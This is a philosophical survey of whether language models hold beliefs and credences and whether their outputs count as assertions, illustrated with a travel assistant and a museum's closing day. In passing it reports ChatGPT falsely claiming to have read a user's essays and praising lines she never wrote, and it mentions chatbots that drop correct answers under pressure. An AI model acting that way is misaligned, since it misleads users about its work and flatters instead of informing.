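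They concluded that the probes had learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports how well such probes work at each layer of a network, measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well in the middle layers.

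An AUROC of 0 means that the probe, rather than guessing, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but reversed the labels. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a statement's activations consisted of just two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 2 if the subject and the description belong together, as "museum" and "closed on Mondays" do, and −2 if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements might add the two numbers.

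| Statement | Truth | First number | Second number | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is closed on Mondays | true | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The museum is closed on Fridays | false | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| The museum is not closed on Fridays | true | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| The museum is not closed on Mondays | false | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the second number were only 0.5 or −0.5 in a later layer, the last two scores would be 0.5 and −0.5, and the probe would classify all four statements correctly.

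Real networks may contain something similar. Friedman and Duede report that Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions connected with truth, one that works for both affirmative and negated statements and one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Friedman and Duede think a model would differ significantly from human thought if it had a whole direction for truth that it rarely used. But the direction that reverses might be an intermediate step, if the network first evaluates the claim without "not" and then reverses the result. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly suggest that a reader of "A and B" might evaluate A and B separately before combining them. They cite a finding by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that probes work better in later layers when sentences are logically more complicated.

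Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, question Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggest that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on negated ones, in models ranging from a small version of Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Friedman and Duede count the paper among those suggesting that many of the problems with negation can be overcome. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.6 would still be a poor guide to what a model believes.

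So the failure on negations does not show that language models lack a general state for truth, and there is decent evidence that some models have one for simple factual statements. But it is hard to show that this state tracks truth and not something closely related. To train a probe, researchers need statements that are clearly true or clearly false. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the true ones will mostly also be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in Western countries. A probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. To find out, researchers would need to test statements that have some of these properties but not others, such as popular misconceptions that the model has good evidence against.

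### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be usefully called one. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: what we decode from the state is mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the results for logically related statements fit together, and rewording a statement does not change its result.
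- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and museums.
- *Use*: the model uses the state in the way that believers use beliefs to decide what to output.

Requiring accuracy creates a problem because beliefs can be false. If every guidebook in the training data wrongly says that a museum closes on Tuesdays, a probe that correctly detects the model's false belief will score lower on accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They prefer to start with easy questions, such as those about capital cities, on which a capable model almost certainly has true beliefs, and to look for false beliefs once a method has proved reliable. This only works if the model's judgments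 about museums appear in its activations in the same way as its judgments about capital cities, which is one reason they ask for uniformity. They accept that a model could track the truth using different states for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

To test whether a model uses this state, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether its answer changed. This shows that the state affects answers about truth, but a belief in M should also affect plans and bookings. It is hard to say in advance exactly how, because a model with the goal of informing users and a model with the goal of deceiving them would both do better with more true beliefs but would produce very different outputs from them.

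### How much coherence to ask for

People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so a state should not be rejected as a belief in M just because the model has no corresponding state for C (the museum is closed on 5 October 2026). Herrmann and Levinstein require only that beliefs be logically consistent, or nearly so, and that degrees of belief roughly follow the rules of probability. Following those rules exactly would be too much to ask, because it would require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated.

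We can fairly expect some consistency even from an ordinary believer. If a method indicates that a model takes "The museum is closed on Mondays" to be true, it should also indicate that the model takes "On Mondays, the museum is closed" to be true and "The museum is not closed on Mondays" to be false. If the model takes "The museum is closed on Mondays and the café is open" to be true, it should take each part to be true as well. When a probe gives incompatible results on such simple sentences, the probe may be at fault rather than the model's beliefs, so a good next step is to ask the model the same questions directly.

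C is different, partly because testing for it with a truth probe requires researchers to feed the model a sentence that expresses C, and the model may then work out for the first time whether C is true. Like the question "Are you sure it's open that day?", the probe shows how the model judges C once someone raises it, not whether the assistant already believed C when it recommended the museum.

Coherence alone is also too weak to identify beliefs. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that searches a network, without using truth labels, for a state with roughly the right logical relations between statements and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many other properties have the same logical relations. For example, if a guidebook is consistent and covers every museum, "true according to the guidebook" behaves exactly like "true" under negation and conjunction,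 but a model could track what is in the guidebook without believing any of it.

### From "museum" and "Monday" to a proposition

To find out what the assistant has in mind while it writes a plan, we would need a method that detects which propositions its activations represent, not just whether the latest sentence is true. Researchers have made more progress in detecting concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to redescribe the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the largest version had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers increased that unit's activity, Claude kept returning to the bridge in its answers.

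If the units for "museum", "closed" and "Monday" are all active in the assistant, it might be representing M, but it might also be processing the question "Is the museum closed on Mondays?" or the sentence "The museum is closed on Tuesdays and the gallery on Mondays". We could not tell which from even a complete list of active concepts, because the list leaves out how the concepts are combined.

Chalmers describes a method that Jiahai Feng and colleagues developed in 2024 to recover whole propositions. Suppose a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru. One probe identifies the names, another identifies the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. The third probe works because when the model connects two items, their activations have matching values in one small part of the activation space. Combining the three results gives the propositions that Greg lives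 in Italy and that Maria lives in Peru, not the other way round.

A similar method might recover something like "closed on: museum, Monday". This would be a step towards claim (c), since the state would have separate parts for the museum and for Monday, and the model could combine these parts with others. Fodor's defenders could reasonably see this as support, although matching values in a space of activations are not much like words in a sentence. But the method finds only the kinds of proposition researchers have prepared it to find. A simple pairing also does not express that M is about every Monday.

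The method also doesn't show what attitude the model has to the proposition. A model has to connect "museum" with "moon" to understand a user who types "The museum is on the moon", even if it doesn't believe the sentence. The case for belief would be stronger if the model could report the contents of the internal state that makes this connection, and if its output changed when researchers altered the state. But even then, the state might affect only the model's output about the museum, which would make it closer to what Dennett calls an opinion than to a belief.

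### Where a model stores a fact

These methods analyze activations, but a standing belief in M would presumably depend on the weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a well-known three-step method for finding where a model stores a fact. Chalmers describes it using the example of the Eiffel Tower.

1. Give the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and record all its activations as it produces "Paris".
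2. Run it again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer produces "Paris".
3. Restore the original activations in one place at a time, and see which restorations bring "Paris" back.

As expected, restoring the activations just before the output worked best. But restoring certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect, which suggested that this layer was important for representing the fact. When researchers adjusted the layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead of "Paris", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower.

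The advice about flights suggests that the edit changed more than one sentence. But the edit worked in only one direction, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that such models seem to handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately, although the two words mean the same. The edit seems to have changed something more like a link from the words "Eiffel Tower" to a place than a state with the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Similarly, an edit might change how the assistant completes "The museum is closed on" but not how it answers "Which attractions are closed on Mondays?"

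Even without this fragility, the method may not show where a fact is stored. If replacing a fuse makes a lamp work again, the lamp needs the fuse, but the fuse does not contain the light. The middle layer might likewise be a stage that many facts have to pass through. To show that some part of it carries one proposition, researchers would have to change that part and find that the model's answers about that proposition changed however the question was worded, while its answers about other propositions stayed the same.

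### Degrees of belief

Truth probes classify statements as true or false, but a model may also be more confident of some statements than of others. Hofweber and colleagues developed their rule for credences by correcting two simpler rules. Their rule compares the probabilities of replies that agree and replies that disagree.

In the earlier example, the assistant's agreeing replies about M had a total probability of 0.56 and its disagreeing replies 0.14. Suppose those totals break down as follows.

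| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Indeed" | 0.16 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.04 |
| Neither, such as "I can't check that" | 0.30 |

The simplest rule is to take the probability of "Yes" as the credence, but 0.40 is too low because it leaves out other ways of agreeing. Adding those gives 0.56, which is still too low because every refusal to answer lowers the figure. Leaving out the last row gives the earlier figure of 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, it may be enough to consider only "Yes" and "No". Here that also gives 0.80 (0.40/0.50), but the two methods will not always agree.

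Keeling and Street object that it is at best unclear how to infer credences from a model's probabilities, because the model assigns them to tokens and not to propositions. The probability of "Yes" is an estimate of how a text continues. If most yes-or-no questions in the training data had the answer "Yes", the model might favour that reply whatever the question was about. Millière and Buckner call this the bridging problem.

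The numbers also depend on a setting called temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more or less predictable. The network gives each token k a score x<sub>k</sub>, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p<sub>k</sub> = e^(x<sub>k</sub>/T) / Σ e^(x<sub>i</sub>/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all tokens. At a temperature of 1, the assistant is four times as likely to say "Yes" as "No", so the version of the rule that uses only these two words gives a credence of 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the credence 0.94. At a temperature of 2, the ratio is 2 to 1 and the credence 0.67. But it would be strange if a user could make the assistant more certain about the museum's hours by changing a setting for how varied its writing should be.

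Keeling and Street accept that we can answer this objection by using the temperature at which developers trained the model, usually 1, because that choice is not arbitrary. They make a similar concession about asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers, provided that the program draws from all the possible tokens according to their probabilities. But they think we still lack a positive reason to believe that these probabilities or counts reflect the model's credences. They consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences at all.

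This objection is strongest against using the formula as a definition. The formula could still be a useful measurement if its numbers predicted other behaviour. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence counts against it. So if the formula gives 0.95 for the museum's closing day and 0.60 for the café's, we can show the assistant equally good evidence against each and see whether it changes its mind more readily about the café. We can also check whether it is more willing to book a trip that depends on the museum's hours than one that depends on the café's. If the numbers predict none of this, they measure only how likely the assistant is to say "Yes".

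### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that probes cannot distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept a proposition is to treat it as a good enough basis for action in a particular situation, whether or not one believes it. For example, a tour guide who thinks the museum probably now opens on Mondays might still plan as if it were closed, because a wasted journey would ruin the day. An internal state of acceptance could influence what a model does on many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

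On Bratman's account, what we accept varies with what is at stake, whereas what we believe responds to evidence and should stay the same across situations. We could test which state the assistant is in by varying how much a mistake would matter while keeping its evidence the same. If it treats the museum as closed on Mondays when the user's tickets are non-refundable but not when they are refundable, it probably accepts M without believing it. A standard probe, trained on statements labeled "true" and "false", would not reveal which state the assistant is in.

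Friedman and Duede compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects by producing an electric field. Scientists had studied in detail how these fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mainly for communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who test the assistant only with true-or-false questions may miss states that matter when it plans a trip.

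Interventions already provide some behavioural evidence, since researchers change an activation and watch what the model does. So Friedman and Duede's argument is not an objection to looking inside models, and they do not present it as one. It shows that changing the supposed state for M should suitably affect the assistant's plans and bookings as well as its answers. They also think that behaviour is enough for many practical purposes. They cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues in which models said whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had read or talked about the issue, both their answers and their choices shifted. Someone deciding whether to rely on such a model would want to know this, whatever was happening inside it. But the experiment does not show whether a single internal state produced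 both shifts. If none did, the next conversation might change the answers without changing the choices.

Representationalists and interpretivists have reason to run many of the same experiments. Representationalists need to know how the assistant behaves to say what a state means and whether it is a belief. Knowing which states guide the assistant's behaviour helps interpretivists predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried, which they need to do.

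Dennett and Fodor would still disagree about some possible results. Suppose the assistant's answers, plans and bookings all fit M, but a separate state controls each, and changing one state leaves the other two unchanged. Dennett could say that the assistant believes M, because attributing that belief still predicts everything it normally does. Fodor could say so only if one of the three states both meant M and played the whole role of a belief. The case may not be far-fetched, since researchers who edited a single fact in Llama 3.3 often changed only some of the model's answers about it.

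## Whether a machine that produces a sentence asserts it

A user of the travel assistant never sees its internal states or the plans it makes for other people. The user sees a sentence, such as "The museum is closed on Mondays" (M), and will probably rely on it as if a travel agent had said it. Four claims about this output are easy to run together:

- the sentence means that the museum is closed on Mondays;
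- the assistant said that the museum is closed on Mondays;
- the assistant asserted it;
- the assistant believes it.

Each claim can hold without the next. If a museum loudspeaker plays a recording of M, the sentence has its usual meaning, but the person who recorded it asserted it, not the loudspeaker. An actor playing a museum guard says M on stage without asserting it, so nobody in the audience could complain if the real museum were open on Mondays. A liar who tells someone M asserts it but believes the opposite.

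In everyday English, "she said that the museum is closed" usually implies that she asserted it. In this section, "say" means only to produce the words, as an actor does when he says his lines.

### How a chatbot's words could refer

In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading every word, and it praised lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that we can call these answers false only if they mean something. In their view, meaning requires little, and a sentence can have it even if the system that produced it has no mind or intentions. Whether the system itself meant anything is a further question.

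Many philosophers require more, because they think that meaningful language depends on intentions to communicate. Another worry is that a language model trained only on text has never had any contact with museums. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this worry with the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts you, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." His message is a false claim about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel. It is about Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their trail would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

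A language model that learned from the same text as Luke also learned from words with a history, so its isolation does not show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community of speakers, and they don't claim to have settled it. Perhaps a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a name as others use it. Luke has this intention and the ants do not, but it is hard to say whether a language model does.

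They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. This is a good reply to the worry about isolation, but it helps less with the worry about intentions, because Izzy is a person and we assume he has them.

### Photocopies and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the name bibliotechnism for the view that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and only pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. On this view, any meaning in a model's text must be derived, like the meaning of a sign on a museum door. They first defend the view and then raise a problem for it.

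A photocopy is the simplest case of derived meaning. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make the copy. But language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying cannot fully explain how their words get their meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald consider a simpler program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence to be meaningless, because only luck put the words together. Another program takes a sentence and swaps its names for others. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because it inherits its structure from the original as well as its words. Lederman and Mahowald think that modern language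 models inherit something similar, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on text that people can understand produces more such text, while one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. M could therefore be meaningful in the derived way even if it appeared nowhere in the training text.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in its training text had used the name for him, so GPT-4 could not have inherited the reference from that text. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws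 a picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before the model drew them.

Human intentions might still enter at some other point, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four.

- The people who rate a model's answers during later training might supply them. But models without this training can probably do the task well enough too.
- The developers might intend the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to report a temperature. But another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its words then meant nothing.
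- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the description fits. But a program that generates prompts at random could produce the same request by chance.
- Readers might give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but it seems to let in too much. If a species of frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and used it only before wet days, we could learn about the weather from the frogs, but they would not be speaking English.

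The problem disappears if the model has intentions, because people introduce names by intending them to refer to something. According to interpretivism, a model has whatever intentions best explain its behaviour, so it could have the intentions needed to introduce a name. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in this sense, but they accept that one could instead deny that the new names refer.

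The evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4, like the chatbot in Shanahan's guessing game, may not have settled on anyone in particular. We could check by asking it repeatedly who Marion Starlight really was. If it sometimes answered Robespierre and sometimes his ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day, it would be hard to maintain that the name had referred to Robespierre all along.

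The philosopher Jessica Pepp has proposed an alternative that requires less of the model. As Millière and Buckner explain, Pepp thinks that someone can borrow an existing name without intending to use it as others do. Children do so, and people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, so mechanical repetition may be enough. For new names, she suggests that a speaker needs only a basic ability to have an object in mind, which comes before language and does not require full beliefs or intentions. A language model might have this ability through processing its input and what it has already written. Her suggestion suits the picture well, since the model is processing the thing it names. It may not work for Robespierre, because the guessing game casts doubt on whether the model had him in mind.

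This matters little for M, because it contains no new names. The proposals of Pepp and of Mandelkern and Linzen, and the idea of derived meaning, each give some reason to think the assistant's sentence means what it seems to mean. Mallory disagrees. He holds that a chatbot's output has meaning only within a game of make-believe.

### From saying to asserting

The assistant is not much like the loudspeaker, because nobody chose its words in advance. Chatbots also seem to ask questions, give warnings, quote people and tell stories, as Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots*. We object if the assistant gives the wrong closing day in answer to a question, but not if it does so in a short story. This suggests that it presents only some of its outputs as fact. That is a reason to take the idea of machine assertion seriously, but whether the assistant really asserts anything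 depends on what assertion is.

On one traditional account, to assert something is to express a belief in it. Liars show that the speaker need not have the belief, but perhaps the speaker must be capable of having it. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion is tied to deciding whether to say what one believes. To assert something in this sense, a machine would need to be able to believe or disbelieve it, and to choose its words with that in mind. Paul Grice's influential theory also requires the speaker to intend that the hearer form a belief, recognise that intention, and form the belief partly because of that recognition. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne note that this may be too demanding even for adults, who often talk without thinking so hard about each other's minds.

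The connection with belief explains why it is absurd to assert "The museum is closed on Mondays, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but by asserting the first, the speaker presents herself as believing what she then denies believing. This is called Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise it. They described a speaker, Robin, who either sincerely made a statement of this kind or read its first half aloud from a school worksheet and then commented that she didn't believe it. The models were more likely to accept that Robin's words made sense when she was reading than when she was speaking sincerely, by 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and 40 if they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the corresponding differences were 6 and 15 points.

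So the models generally distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it out. But Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what it could say in various situations and, separately, what situations a speaker might be in, given what she said. If the models had understood Robin by working out what they would say in her place, the two sets of answers should have matched, but they did not. The written reasoning of some models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the models make assertions themselves.

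Other philosophers define assertion by a rule. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), an earlier book by Cappelen and Dever, lists several candidates, including that one must assert only what is true, only what one has warrant for, or only what one knows. Someone who breaks the rule still asserts something, but does so improperly. The assistant can therefore assert M without knowing it, as long as the rule applies to the assistant in the way that the rules of chess apply to someone playing chess and not to a cat that knocks over a bishop.

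Critics sometimes assume that the rule applies to chatbots. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and describes this as an assertion that claims knowledge the model lacks. This criticism is fair if a model can assert things. If no rule of assertion applies to the model, it has not broken one, though a wrong time could still cause the user to miss the meeting.

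A third account treats assertion as a commitment. Someone who asserts a claim becomes responsible for defending it against reasonable challenges, giving reasons for it, not contradicting it a moment later, and withdrawing it if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne think that advanced chatbots meet these expectations to an impressive degree, though far from perfectly. A chatbot that withdraws correct answers whenever users complain does not meet them, because retracting a claim under mere pressure isn't taking responsibility for it.

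On Stalnaker's account, to assert M is to propose adding it to the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation take for granted. If the user accepts M, the assistant can suggest Sunday without repeating why. The assistant needs to track which proposals the user has accepted, and the text of the conversation is not enough for this because it also contains proposals that failed. If the user replies that the museum now opens on Mondays, and the assistant keeps planning around M without comment, it has treated a rejected proposal as accepted. This account may require less belief than the others, since people can take a claim for granted in a conversation without believing it.

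### What would count as a sanction

If assertion depends on a rule or a commitment, there must presumably be some way to hold the speaker to it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an entity to assert something. First, it must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are. They think a model with only pre-training does not meet this requirement, but one that developers have trained to be correct may. Second, those who interact with the entity must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that even the better-trained models fail this one.

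Williams and Bayne say that sanctioning, on this view, requires that other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and human ratings shape how chatbots behave. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a present chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but nobody would say that we had sanctioned it or that its readings were assertions.

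We can withdraw the travel assistant, retrain it or stop using it. Whether any of this counts as a sanction depends on whether the assistant has interests. Butlin and Viebahn think that to have interests, it would probably have to be conscious or care about something. An assistant that pursues a goal through many steps is a harder case than the thermometer, because it will book fewer tickets if users stop trusting it. But if it only quasi-desires to book tickets, booking fewer may be no worse for it than a chair in the way is for a robot vacuum cleaner.

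One might object that some people don't care about their credibility either. A travel agent on her last day at work who doesn't care what her customers think of her can still assert M. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still someone others can sanction, even if she doesn't mind this particular loss. That seems right, but it means their requirement is more about what kind of thing the speaker is than about what happens after a particular statement.

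The linguist David Schlangen (2025) made a similar requirement explicit in a keynote talk, arguing that assertion requires personhood and that language models do not assert because they are not persons. He also set out the reverse argument, that if language models do assert, they must be persons. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd must deny either that models assert or that only persons can.

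Williams and Bayne avoid this choice by saying that chatbots make proto-assertions. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked what she did today has only some of what assertion requires. She partly understands the word and can learn from correction, but she has no reputation to protect. Chatbots have a different mixture of the same features. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel have argued against such degrees, because they think an utterance either is an assertion or is not. This is hard to accept because it is implausible that a child begins to assert things on a single day. But if we call M a proto-assertion, a user still needs to know which features are present, especially whether the assistant corrects its mistakes, which matters much more than whether it minds making them.

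### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps somebody else asserts M through the assistant. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that machines might speak as a child does when her father sends her to buy flour. The girl speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever it issues.

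This works well if the museum itself runs the travel assistant and endorses its answers about opening hours. A visitor who finds the doors locked can then complain that the museum said it would be open. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer may never have heard of the museum and no employee reads the answer before the user does. If the developer asserted everything its chatbot outputs, it would constantly contradict itself, since chatbots give different answers to different users.

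Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which Williams and Bayne also discuss. Someone who reads out another person's script only passes on that person's assertion. A spokesperson who is free to choose the words also makes her own claims about what her employer thinks, and we can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that chooses its words is more like the spokesperson, so the question of whether it can assert anything itself is still open.

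Responsibility can also pass to whoever uses the text. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the editor of the journal *Ethics* says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take moral or legal responsibility for what they produce, and that human authors who use them must take responsibility for the assertions in the paper. On this policy, a false sentence that a chatbot drafted becomes the author's false assertion when she submits it, though before then it may have been a meaningful sentence that nobody had asserted.

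### What follows from an assertion

Suppose the assistant outputs M and D (5 October 2026 is a Monday) and then stops. C (the museum is closed on 5 October 2026) follows, but the assistant has not asserted C. A user who claims that it did misreports what it said, however obvious the inference is.

Reports of assertion are even less closed under logical consequence than reports of belief. A perfect reasoner who was certain of M and D would believe C, but might not assert it, perhaps because the user could easily work it out. So even closure under recognised implication, which nearly holds for belief, fails for assertion. However, asserting a conjunction still seems to include asserting each of its parts.

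A speaker can also convey a claim without asserting it. If a user asks, "Can I visit on Monday 5 October?" and the assistant answers, "The museum is closed on Mondays", the user can fairly tell a friend that the answer was no.

Speakers are committed to more than they assert. Someone who has asserted M and D cannot deny C without taking one of them back. A mathematician who asserted the axioms of arithmetic in 1950 was committed to Fermat's last theorem, although nobody could have blamed her for not knowing it. But speakers may not be committed to everything that follows from their assertions. In Makinson's example, an author asserts every statement in a long book and adds in the preface that some of them are probably wrong, and we do not usually accuse such an author of taking back what she asserted.

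Suppose the assistant outputs M and D and then recommends the museum for 5 October. If it can undertake commitments at all, we can describe its position as follows.

| Proposition | Did it say this? | Is it committed to this? | Does it believe this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: the museum is closed on Mondays | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it leaves the museum out of its other Monday plans |
| D: 5 October 2026 is a Monday | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it uses the right weekday elsewhere |
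| C: the museum is closed on 5 October 2026 | No | Yes, because C follows from M and D | Not if it has yet to connect them |
| The museum is open on 5 October 2026 | No | Yes, because the recommendation takes it for granted | Perhaps, or it may not have considered the question |

The assistant is committed to a contradiction that it never stated and may not believe. The user can point this out and ask it to withdraw something, without first deciding what the assistant believes. If it withdraws the recommendation, this is some evidence that it believed M, unless it is just withdrawing whichever sentence the user seems to dislike.

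### Whether a machine could assert without believing

On the commitment account, a liar is as committed to M as an honest speaker, so asserting M does not require believing it. One version of the rule-based account allows some assertions made without belief to be proper. Zheng and colleagues describe the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's view that a speaker should assert something only if it would be reasonable for her to believe it, and that this should be part of her reason for asserting it. Someone who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk can properly say that it is safe, even if she still expects it to give way under her. An assistant might likewise have good grounds for M from the museum's website even if the state that guides its plans does not reflect them. But Lackey's rule depends on what it would be reasonable for the speaker to believe, so it seems to be meant for speakers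 who can believe things.

It is harder to say whether something with no beliefs at all could undertake a commitment. A museum can be bound by the hours on its website even if the employee who posted them has left and nobody there has thought about them since. But the museum has staff who can apologise, correct the page or refund a ticket. If the assistant's deployer does these things on its behalf, it is natural to say the deployer made the assertion. If the assistant itself defends M against bad objections, withdraws it when the evidence changes and plans in line with it, it has many of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel counts towards believing M. A machine that kept its commitments only in conversation could still fall well short of belief, like a travel agent who defends the company's official opening hours but privately plans around different ones.

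Someone who thinks assertion doesn't require belief could say that a machine is committed to a claim simply because people treat it as committed. But then people could make a parrot an asserter by agreeing to hold it to whatever it said.
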